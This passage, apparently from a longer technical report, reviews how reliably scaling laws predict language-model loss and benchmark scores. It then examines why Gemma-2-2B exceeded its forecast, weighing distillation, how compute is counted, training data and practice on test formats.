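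Nobody plans a large run from models trained on a few hundred thousand tokens, but models trained on far more can also depart from the law. Lourie and colleagues measured each model at eight points in training and discarded the first two, at about 4 and 8 tokens per parameter, because the law fitted them poorly. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, though they suspect that tuning the warm-up and batch size for such short runs would help. Some researchers change the formula so that it gives sensible results with little data, but dropping the shortest runs is common. According to Li and colleagues, Hoffmann's team excluded early checkpoints, and other teams have removed their smallest models.

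### Predicting smaller models from larger ones

None of the loss studies described so far fitted a law to large, well-trained models and used it to predict the loss of smaller ones, which would be the natural check here. Kaplan, Hoffmann, Porian, Gadre, Lourie and Marin all worked upwards from small models. Li and colleagues report that most papers they surveyed do not meaningfully validate their laws, and that those that do mainly test them on larger models. Montgomery and colleagues did test two models below their fitting range, but only two to three times below it, and on benchmark scores rather than loss.

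Pearce and Song's experiment with five tiny models is the closest thing to a test of whether loss scaling extends to smaller models. The largest of the five had 4.6 million parameters, compared with about 44 million for Hoffmann's smallest model, yet the best model size still grew with compute as C^0.49. This supports using Hoffmann's rule for splitting compute between model size and data on models a tenth the size of his smallest or less. It doesn't show whether his formula would predict the losses themselves, and the models differed from his in their data, vocabulary and very short context of 16 tokens.

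Evidence from small models suggests that the predicted loss could be either too low or too high. A law fitted to well-tuned large models would predict too low a loss for small ones trained with the same warm-up and batch size, possibly by 0.5 or more, based on Porian and colleagues' results. For extremely short runs it would predict too high a loss, because the formula's loss grows without limit. One probable reason for the lack of tests is that developers rarely need such forecasts, since a small model is usually cheap enough to train and measure directly.

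## How far do predictions of benchmark scores hold?

Developers and forecasters care about loss mainly because it indicates a model's abilities, which they measure with benchmarks. Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss because a benchmark usually records only whether an answer is right. The probability that a small model assigns to the right answer can therefore rise while its score barely changes. Marin reports that its Delphi models score near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, even where the probabilities they assign to right answers improve smoothly. Marin fitted Delphi's law to models trained with at most 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so those models' scores are almost useless for predicting the scores of larger ones.

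Forecasters have therefore tended to extrapolate benchmark scores less far than loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with 10,000 times less compute, but its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models with 1,000 times less. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of their two large runs using 300 times less compute, but the average error rate on benchmarks using only 20 times less.

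### Two routes from compute to a score

The direct route fits a curve to the scores themselves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four options, for example, a raw accuracy of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, and −ln 0.40 is 0.92. If α is 0.30, ten times the compute halves this to 0.46. That gives a rescaled accuracy of 0.63, or 0.72 in the original units. The resulting curve is S-shaped, and it approaches a perfect score as compute grows.

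In the other route, the forecaster first predicts the loss, or some other smooth measure, from compute, and then uses a second curve to turn that measure into a score. Meta did this for Llama 3, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the smooth measure and an S-shaped second curve. Small models that score no better than chance can still help fit the first curve. The second curve does not involve compute, so the forecaster can fit it to stronger models from other developers.

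The drawback is that any error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted score, multiplied by the slope of the second curve. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic curve and rises from 0.30 to 0.70 as the loss falls by 0.2. At an accuracy of 0.50, the slope is about 2.1, so a loss forecast that is 0.02 too high makes the predicted accuracy about 0.04 too low. At an accuracy of 0.90, the curve is flatter, and the same loss error shifts the prediction by only about 0.015. Loss errors of about 0.02 do occur in practice. *Meta Models* (2026), a study of machine-learning methods that predict the results of training runs, reports an average error of 0.018 in Marin's own loss forecasts for the seven larger Delphi models that Marin held out.

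The second curve also has an error. If it is off by 0.03, the forecast misses by 0.07 when this error is in the same direction as the 0.04 error from the first curve, and by 0.01 when it is in the opposite direction. If the errors are independent and these are their typical sizes, the typical combined error is √(0.04² + 0.03²), or 0.05.

Errors don't have to grow much from one step to the next. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used a "model ladder", a series of small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the first step was off by 1.3% and 0.2% for the two models, the second step by 0.3% and 0.5%, and the complete forecasts of accuracy by 1.3% and 0.7%. On four other tasks, however, the average error was 6.9 percentage points. Krajewski and colleagues also point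 out that the ladder needs tests in which the model ranks a fixed set of answers, and that it is unclear which smooth measure to use when a model has to write code or work out a number.

### A direct law tested at up to seven times the compute

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For their main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the direct law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

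The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. The SciQ error was small partly because the larger models already answered about 93% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a large error. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, the error was 1.5 points, or 13% of the score, because the models solved only about one problem in nine.

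The test also favours tasks on which scores have already begun to improve. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such low scores are noisy. That is sensible, but it means the law can't be used to predict when a model will start to make progress on a task. They acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some level of compute, which differs between tasks.

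They also compared the direct route with the two-step route on their own models. The "broken" power law in the table is a more flexible direct formula whose slope can change once.

| Method | Typical misfit to fitted models | Average forecast error | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 0.011 | 0.015 | 2.0% |
| Direct, broken power law | 0.007 | 0.020 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, linear second curve | 0.023 | 0.044 | 6.7% |
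| Two steps, logistic second curve | 0.017 | 0.047 | 6.4% |

The two-step forecasts were about three times as far off as those of the simple direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors compounding between the steps, and say that the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better. On average, though, they fitted those models worse too (first column), so part of their forecast error may come from poorly chosen curves rather than from having two steps.

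The paper describes its average errors as covering all benchmarks, but for both direct methods they match the average over only five multiple-choice tests: the two ARC sets of science questions, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Over all twelve benchmarks, the simple direct law's average error is 2.0 points rather than 1.5. The result is good evidence against the two-step route on those five tests, but it provides little evidence about mathematics or code, where the direct law did worst in relative terms.

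Of the four methods, the broken power law most closely matched the models it was fitted to, but it forecast less accurately than the simple power law. Its extra flexibility helped it match those models, but it probably fitted some of the noise in their results too.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, to cover over-trained models. They tested it on runs with more compute than any in the fit and on runs with 160 tokens per parameter, a ratio the fit did not include. The average error was 1.8 points, or 6.4% of the score.

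### Pass rates over longer distances

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested longer extrapolations on GSM8K. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so pass@k can measure abilities that hardly show in a single attempt.

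Their law resembles the direct one above but adds a floor:

−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

The constants E₀, C₀ and α depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the law to Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Because they also used checkpoints saved during training, their data covered about five orders of magnitude in compute. To backtest the law, they refitted it repeatedly, each time with a lower cap on compute, and checked how well it still predicted the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, which used 2.16 × 10^22 FLOPs.

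Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were useful as long as the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth. Below those levels, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

Even the good forecasts are less precise than they may sound, because the errors are measured on the logarithm of the pass rate. For 1 or 100 attempts, the relative error levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate is 2%, its negative logarithm is 3.9, and a 10% error gives forecasts between 1.4% and 3.0%. If the true pass rate is 90%, the same relative error gives forecasts between 89% and 91%. For 10,000 attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues report only that the relative error levelled off below 100%. An error of nearly 100% could still be a small miss in percentage points if nearly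 every problem gets solved at least once. With a true pass rate of 95%, even doubling the logarithm gives a forecast of 90%.

The floor E₀ shows that such a fit is a poor guide to performance at very large compute. For a single attempt, the fitted floor is about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or 14%. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens to the same models. Its floor was 3.87, which implies a limit of only 2%, yet the two laws predicted the 12-billion-parameter model about equally well. Krajewski and colleagues' larger models, with similar compute, solved roughly 58% of GSM8K problems. The limits therefore apply at best to Pythia's training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues included mathematical text in their training data, which probably explains much of the difference.

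In the middle of training, the learning rate has not yet fallen, which raises a checkpoint's loss. A law fitted largely to such checkpoints may therefore underestimate how well a finished model will perform.

### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

Marin attempted the longest extrapolation of these open studies. It used the same 81 small runs as in its loss forecast to predict the performance of the same held-out models on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The largest of these models was trained with 333 times the largest compute budget in the fit.

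Since the small models score near chance, Marin used the two-step method, which does not require the Delphi models in the fit to solve any problems. Marin first predicted a smooth measure from compute. For MMLU, this measure is the log-probability that the model assigns to each answer option, and for GSM8K and HumanEval, it is the model's loss per byte of text. Marin then converted the predicted measures into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi suite.

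This avoids the lack of signal at small scale but reintroduces the differences between developers. The second curve is accurate for Delphi only if a Delphi model scores as well as an outside model with the same loss. An outside model that saw more worked examples in training might produce answers in the required format more reliably and score higher without predicting text any better. Marin's description of the largest Delphi model gives the 0.2% error for loss but doesn't give the errors for the three benchmarks, so the loss result doesn't show that the score forecasts were equally accurate.

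*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests another approach to the problem on the Delphi models. It gives the models hints of varying strength, so that even weak ones solve some problems, and fits one law to the scores at all hint levels. Setting the hint level to zero then gives a forecast for larger models working unaided. The study includes only benchmarks on which some models in a family score zero and others score above zero, which is the hard case for an ordinary fit. The joint law fits the scores closely, but as the broken power law showed, a close fit does not guarantee a good forecast.

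### Boundaries fitted to thousands of models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than the score of a particular model. It uses about 7,000 models, most of them trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOPs, the estimated attainable accuracy is 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

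To check whether the boundary holds for newer models, they sorted the models from one public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They then fitted the boundary to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That result is weaker than it looks. The target share is 98% and the share can't exceed 100%, so the boundary can't be more than 2 points off in that direction. A share of 96% is also only 2 points off, but it means that 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. The measure also doesn't show by how much they beat it. Zhang and colleagues compare the S-shaped curve with a boundary that stays at one fixed score regardless of compute. In later periods, the fixed boundary had an average calibration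 error of 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the curve. Taking compute into account helped, but the fixed boundary was already fairly close by this measure.

Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only where the compute of the old and new models overlapped, so they tested extrapolation to newer models but not to larger or smaller amounts of compute.

The boundary still did not hold for mathematics, where newer models exceeded it more often than expected. A related statistical model that includes release dates was used to estimate the attainable scores of models with 13 billion parameters. On the hardest MATH problems, the estimated score rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. A forecast based only on the early models and their size would have missed nearly all of this progress in mathematics.

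### Most tasks did not follow a simple trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, plotting each score against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a predictable trend, meaning a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores variously fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

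Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse a comparison between training sets. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on source code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on the two sets followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 but different curves when it was measured on code.

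A likely reason is that RedPajama includes source code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily improving its common sense, so its HellaSwag score is lower than its loss would suggest. This is a serious problem for the two-step route, because a forecaster has to choose which text to measure the loss on. The direct route avoids the problem because it doesn't use the loss.

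Trends also varied between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and a second group, and showed three on which the pattern differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose steadily in the second group's models but not in those of Gadre and colleagues, who had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre and colleagues' models showed a trend but the second group's did not. Lourie and colleagues attributed the BoolQ difference to the second group's models covering too narrow a range of losses for the trend to be visible.

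Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by classifying the shape of each trend. They did not measure how far an extrapolation would have missed, so the figure is not a failure rate for forecasts. A task whose score jumps suddenly counts as irregular, although an S-shaped curve might predict it well once some of the fitted models are past the jump. They also limit their conclusion to "current practice" and expect that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

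### Do averages, smoother measures and a fixed recipe help?

Defenders of benchmark forecasts reply that scores are predictable if forecasters average over tasks, use a smoother measure than accuracy and keep the training recipe fixed.

There is good evidence that averaging scores over many tasks makes them easier to predict. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated scores by one order of magnitude in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks from the wider BIG-Bench collection. Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging 23 tasks would reduce an error of 18 points to about 4. The observed error of 6 points suggests that some of the error is common to many tasks.

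But a forecast of an average score can be accurate while the forecasts for single tasks are poor. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate over 17 tasks, which they chose because small models already did clearly better than chance on them. Such a forecast is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the next model will write working code. Zhang and colleagues found that their boundary rises more steadily with compute than the scores of individual pretrained models do, but it has a similar limitation, because a developer's own model may score well below it.

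Smoother measures help detect progress that accuracy misses. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that combining statistics such as how highly a model ranks each next token in an expert-written solution forecast later performance better than loss or compute did. Turning a smooth measure back into a score is difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a law that predicts the pass rate from the probability a model assigns to reference solutions. Its constants stayed stable even when it was fitted only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, a far larger gap than for the other laws. Yet its forecasts of the pass rate were no better overall, being slightly more accurate for few attempts and slightly less accurate for many. A forecaster would also first have to predict the new model's probabilities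 from compute, which adds another source of error.

Keeping the training recipe fixed is important for predicting benchmark scores, but it is not enough. Montgomery and colleagues' predictions missed by 4 to 9 points at up to 13 times the fitted compute, and those errors included differences between developers. Krajewski and colleagues held the recipe fixed and missed by 2 points at up to 6.7 times the fitted compute. But Gadre and colleagues also trained their models in a consistent way, and most of their 46 tasks were still irregular. The training data also determines which tasks can be forecast at all. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate, although eight other benchmarks still followed the direct law.

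Krajewski and colleagues' regular results probably differ from Lourie and colleagues' irregular ones mainly because of the choice of tasks and runs. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks, dropped scores close to chance and fitted S-shaped curves, while Lourie and colleagues counted every task and looked for straight lines. The reply to the critics is therefore well supported for tasks on which the fitted models have already begun to improve, over distances of up to about one order of magnitude. For distances of up to two orders, the main support comes from one family of models on one mathematics test, with errors that can change a low pass rate by half. For tasks that the fitted models can't yet do, the methods from Marin and *Hinted Scaling Laws* can produce a forecast, but the published error figures don't show how accurate it would be.

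The table compares the tests. "Points" are percentage points, and distance refers to compute unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | Fitted on | Distance extrapolated | What it predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Published models from several families | 10 times | BIG-Bench Hard average; single BIG-Bench tasks | 6 points; 18 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 5 to 10 times the parameters | MMLU accuracy; four other tasks | 1.3% and 0.7% for the two models; 6.9 points |
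| Krajewski and colleagues | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs | Up to 6.7 times | Accuracy on twelve benchmarks | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pythia checkpoints below a varying cap | About 100 times; about 30 times for 10,000 attempts | Negative log of the GSM8K pass rate | About 10%; below 100% for 10,000 attempts |
| Marin | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs | Up to 333 times | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval | None given with the model |
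| Zhang and colleagues | Models from one period | None in compute; one period ahead in time | Score that 98% of models stay below | Share below within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |

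## Why do some models miss the curve by far more than others?

Gemma-2-2B scored 26 percentage points above its forecast on common sense questions, more than five times the average error for the other four models in the same test. Montgomery and colleagues note that their law did worst on this model and much better on larger models in the same family, but they don't explain why. Possible causes include distillation, how researchers count compute, the training data, practice on similar questions and the test itself. Published experiments give rough estimates of how much several of these matter.

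### How much compute would explain each score?

Misses in percentage points are hard to compare, because the same advantage moves a score much more where the curve is steep than where it is flat. We can instead find the compute at which the fitted curve reaches a model's observed score, and divide it by the compute the model used. A ratio of 2 means the model did as well as the curve predicts for twice its compute.

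For common sense, turning the fitted formula around gives

equivalent compute = (1.5 × 10^28) × (−ln(1 − P) / 99.39)^(1/0.40)

where P is the observed score. Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.64, and −ln(0.36) is 1.02. Dividing by 99.39, raising the result to the power 2.5 and multiplying by 1.5 × 10^28 gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. The model used 2.4 × 10^22, so the ratio is 6.7. The table shows the same calculation for every test model and task, assuming prompts long enough to be fully useful.

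| Model | Common sense | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.7 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The published constants are rounded, so the last digits of the ratios are unreliable. Rounding alone could put Gemma-2-27B's common sense ratio between 0.32 and 0.37, and Gemma-2-2B's ratios on the other two tasks between 7 and 9. Uncertainty about the exponent matters more. Changing it by 0.07, roughly its standard error, shifts the common sense ratio between 1.2 and 2.1 for Gemma-2-9B and between 0.26 and 0.51 for Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-2-2B's ratio stays between 6.3 and 7.3 because its score is close to Llama-2-13B's, so matching it requires little extrapolation.

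Gemma-2-2B did about as well as Llama-2-13B on all three tasks, so it isn't especially good at common sense. It misses the common sense curve by 26 points and the other two by only 6 or 7 because, at its level of compute, the common sense curve is about five times as steep as the others.

A better recipe shared by the whole Gemma-2 family can't explain the common sense ratios, which differ by a factor of 19. If we credit all three models with 1.5 times their real compute (the geometric mean of their ratios), the 2B model still beats its forecast by 21 points and the 27B model still falls 12 points short. The cause must differ between the sizes, or its effect must fade as models grow.

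### Distillation

Google used distillation to train the 2B and 9B models but not the 27B. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. It therefore also learns which tokens other than the actual next one would have been plausible, and gets more information from the same text.

*Gemma 2* reports a direct test of distillation. Google trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. Distillation raised its average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. If distillation also added 7.4 points to the released model's common sense score, that score would have been about 0.57 without it, and the compute ratio would fall from 6.7 to 4.0. Distillation would then explain a little over a quarter of the miss on a log scale. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the released model was trained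 on four times as much text.

A second comparison in the same report measured perplexity, where lower is better:

| Parameters | From scratch | Distilled from a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400-million-parameter model matched the billion-parameter model trained from scratch. If both were trained on the same amount of text, distillation had the same effect as increasing the smaller model's training compute about 2.5 times.

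This doesn't count the teacher's compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) splits the total into three parts: training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher. Google's comparison was meant to imitate distilling the 9B model from a 27B one. If the 2B model's teacher was also 27B, running it over 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than four times the student's training compute.

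| Compute counted | Total (FLOPs) | Common sense forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.38 |
| Also running the teacher | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.61 |
| Also training the teacher | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.94 |

We shouldn't read much into the middle forecast being only 3 points below the observed score of 0.64. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A large teacher and a small one with the same loss would therefore produce equally good students, although the large one takes more compute to run. The table mainly shows that a distilled model has no single obvious figure for training compute to put into a scaling law.

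Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, and did so sooner for smaller students. Improving the teacher helped only up to a point, after which it made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate the teacher well. If a teacher had to be trained for a single student, training that student directly was a better use of the total compute.

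These results make it hard to attribute the difference between the 2B and 9B models to distillation. Google trained both on roughly 1,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal amount, and with that much training the smaller student should have less left to gain. Google's perplexity results also show a similar gain from distillation at each size, yet the 2B model's common sense ratio is more than four times the 9B model's. The effect of distillation may also vary with the skill being tested. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) concerns a later stage of training, but the finding in its title suggests that a single benchmark average won't capture the effect.

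### The same compute, split differently

The Llama-2 law doesn't account for how compute is split between parameters and tokens. Meta trained every Llama-2 model on 2 trillion tokens, so the models in the fit differ in compute only because they differ in size.

This can't explain Gemma-2-2B's result. Google also trained that model on 2 trillion tokens, so a Llama-2 model with the same compute would have had the same number of parameters.

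Qwen-2.5-0.5B is very different. It was trained on 18 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, which implies about 0.35 billion non-embedding parameters. The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to compare it with a hypothetical Llama-2 model trained with the same compute.

| | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Imaginary Llama-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.35 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 2 trillion |
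| Tokens per parameter | 51,000 | 630 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Data penalty | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Predicted loss | 2.27 | 2.08 |

The Qwen model's loss should be much higher, since its parameter penalty alone keeps the loss above about 2.19. A Llama-2 model would need only 0.54 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.27, and training it would take 6.5 × 10^21 FLOPs, about a sixth of the compute Alibaba used.

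At that lower compute, the common sense curve predicts a score of about 0.25, but the Qwen model scored 0.44. Correcting for the split therefore increases the forecast's miss from less than a point to about 20 points. It also raises the compute ratio from 1.1 to 6.3, almost the same as Gemma-2-2B's. The original forecast was apparently accurate by luck, because the model was far too small for its compute and something else about its training made up for that.

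The size of this correction is uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their constants from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, and because a forecast of 0.25 is below the score expected from guessing. Measured from that score, the miss would be closer to 11 points. On translation, though, the correction removes about two-thirds of the error by lowering the forecast from 0.12 to 0.08, against an actual score of 0.06.

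The split matters less for the larger Gemma models. The same correction raises the 9B model's common sense ratio from 1.5 to 2.3 and lowers the 27B model's from 0.35 to 0.26, which widens the gap between them.

Montgomery and colleagues also leave the embeddings out of their parameter counts, which is a small problem because Gemma-2 uses them as its output layer too. Google uses a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens for every model size, so this layer has 0.59 billion parameters in the 2B model, and the rest of the network has 2.02 billion. Counting the layer would raise the 2B model's training compute by 29% and its common sense forecast from 0.38 to 0.41. The 27B model's compute would rise by only about 5%.

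### Better data, or practice for the test?

Developers also choose different training texts. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) tried to predict the benchmark performance of 92 openly available models. Adding information about data and design made the predictions 3% to 28% better than using only model size and number of training tokens. Models with 15% to 25% code in their training data had the best balance between language and programming tasks, and models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful.

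Those are average relationships across many models, so we can't use them to work out how much Google's data helped Gemma-2-2B. Google chose the family's data mixture by comparing models trained on different mixtures, but all three sizes draw on the same kinds of sources. Better data is therefore a good explanation for an advantage over Llama-2, but it doesn't explain well why the Gemma-2 models differ from each other.

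Training data can also prepare a model for a particular kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from cheating, in which a developer trains on the actual test questions. Developers train on the test task when they add other multiple-choice questions to the data or choose a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. The paper gives the first Gemma models and Llama 3 as examples.

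One study compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. At the same compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

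Their results on ARC and HellaSwag are the most relevant to Gemma-2-2B because both tests are part of Montgomery and colleagues' common sense set. Researchers can grade such tests in two ways. In the "cloze" form, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt also lists all the options, and the model has to name one.

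| Newer models' lead, in points | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more. Montgomery and colleagues had their models name an option, and compared newer models with a law fitted to Llama-2, which Meta released in July 2023. We would therefore expect Gemma-2-2B to lead by about 12 points even if it had no other advantage.

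The demonstrations in Montgomery and colleagues' prompts may not have been enough to teach Llama-2 the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used demonstrations, 25 for ARC and 10 for HellaSwag, and the older models still lagged.

Practice may help small models more than large ones, which would fit the pattern here. On MMLU, the older models stayed near chance until about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to improve at about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOPs. A model with compute near the old threshold, like Gemma-2-2B, could therefore benefit greatly, while a large model can already handle the format. This is only a possibility, because the researchers estimated one average lead for all levels of compute, and MMLU is harder than most common sense tests.

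Practice and distillation seem to be separate advantages. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models practice without a training set. They used reinforcement learning first on a single solved example, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this practice, versions of a mathematics model that other teams had fine-tuned scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, except that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead. Those models learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, however, so their distillation may not work in the same way as Google's.

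### Could the test itself be at fault?

Montgomery and colleagues' software did not support the 4,096-token attention windows in half of Gemma-2's layers, but they kept Gemma's prompts to about that length, so those layers could attend to the whole prompt anyway. Google also found that shrinking the windows from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens in the 9B model raised its perplexity only from 1.63 to 1.64. Any problem would have affected all three model sizes, and probably lowered their scores.

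Prompt wording is a more serious concern, though still a small one for Gemma-2-2B. Google tested its models on MMLU with 12 combinations of format and scoring method. The standard deviation was 2.1 points for the 2B model and about 1 point for the larger two, compared with 6.9 points for another developer's model, Mistral 7B. If Llama-2 is as sensitive as Mistral 7B, an unfavorable format could have lowered the whole fitted curve by several points and made every other family look better by comparison.

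Google's evaluations suggest that the high score is real. Six of the benchmarks it reports are also in Montgomery and colleagues' common sense set. Gemma-2-2B averages 68.5 on them, the 9B model 75.7 and the 27B model 77.8, so the gains from 2B to 27B are modest there too. The original Gemma 2B, which Google trained without distillation on 3 trillion tokens, averages 64.5. Gemma-2-2B leads it by only 4 points, far less than its 26-point lead over the Llama-2 forecast. One likely reason is that practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores less under cloze grading, the usual method for ARC and HellaSwag.

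### What is left over

If we take the estimates at face value, practice explains about 12 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 points, distillation about 7 and the uncounted output layer about 3. The remaining 4 could easily come from better data or from the shape of the curve. But the estimates come from different models and tests, and they probably overlap. For example, a student model can pick up its teacher's skill at multiple-choice questions, and we would then count that skill twice.

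The same causes should have helped the larger models too. Practice and distillation together would lift the 9B model's forecast from 0.77 to 0.96, but the model scored 0.82. Practice alone would lift the 27B model's forecast above 1. The obvious explanation for the shortfall is a practical ceiling on the test. If we refit the curve with a ceiling of 0.85, the three common sense ratios become about 6.7, 2.6 and 0.9. The 27B model then looks ordinary, and the other two are in the order we would expect if practice helps small models most.

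Translation doesn't fit this account. The Gemma ratios for translation are 8, 1.5 and 0.33, almost the same as for common sense, although translation has no multiple-choice questions and its scores are far below any plausible ceiling. If distillation accounts for a factor of 2.5, the 2B model still did as well as the law predicts for about three times its compute. The fitted translation curve is probably too steep, since Llama-2-70B also fell short of it. That would help explain the 27B model's low ratio, but not the 2B model's high one, which hardly depends on extrapolation.

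### Giving each family its own efficiency

Instead of explaining each family's advantage, a forecaster can measure it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any themselves. They assume that all models draw on the same few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities:

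capability = θ × log C + ν

Here each family has its own constants, ν for its starting capability and θ for how much it gains from more compute. An S-shaped curve shared by all families then turns capability into a score on the task of interest.

To measure capabilities, Ruan and colleagues looked for common patterns in the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three patterns accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a general measure of ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Within most families, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

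They also convert each model's capability into the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it. This works like the ratios above but draws on several benchmarks instead of one, so an odd result on a single test matters less.

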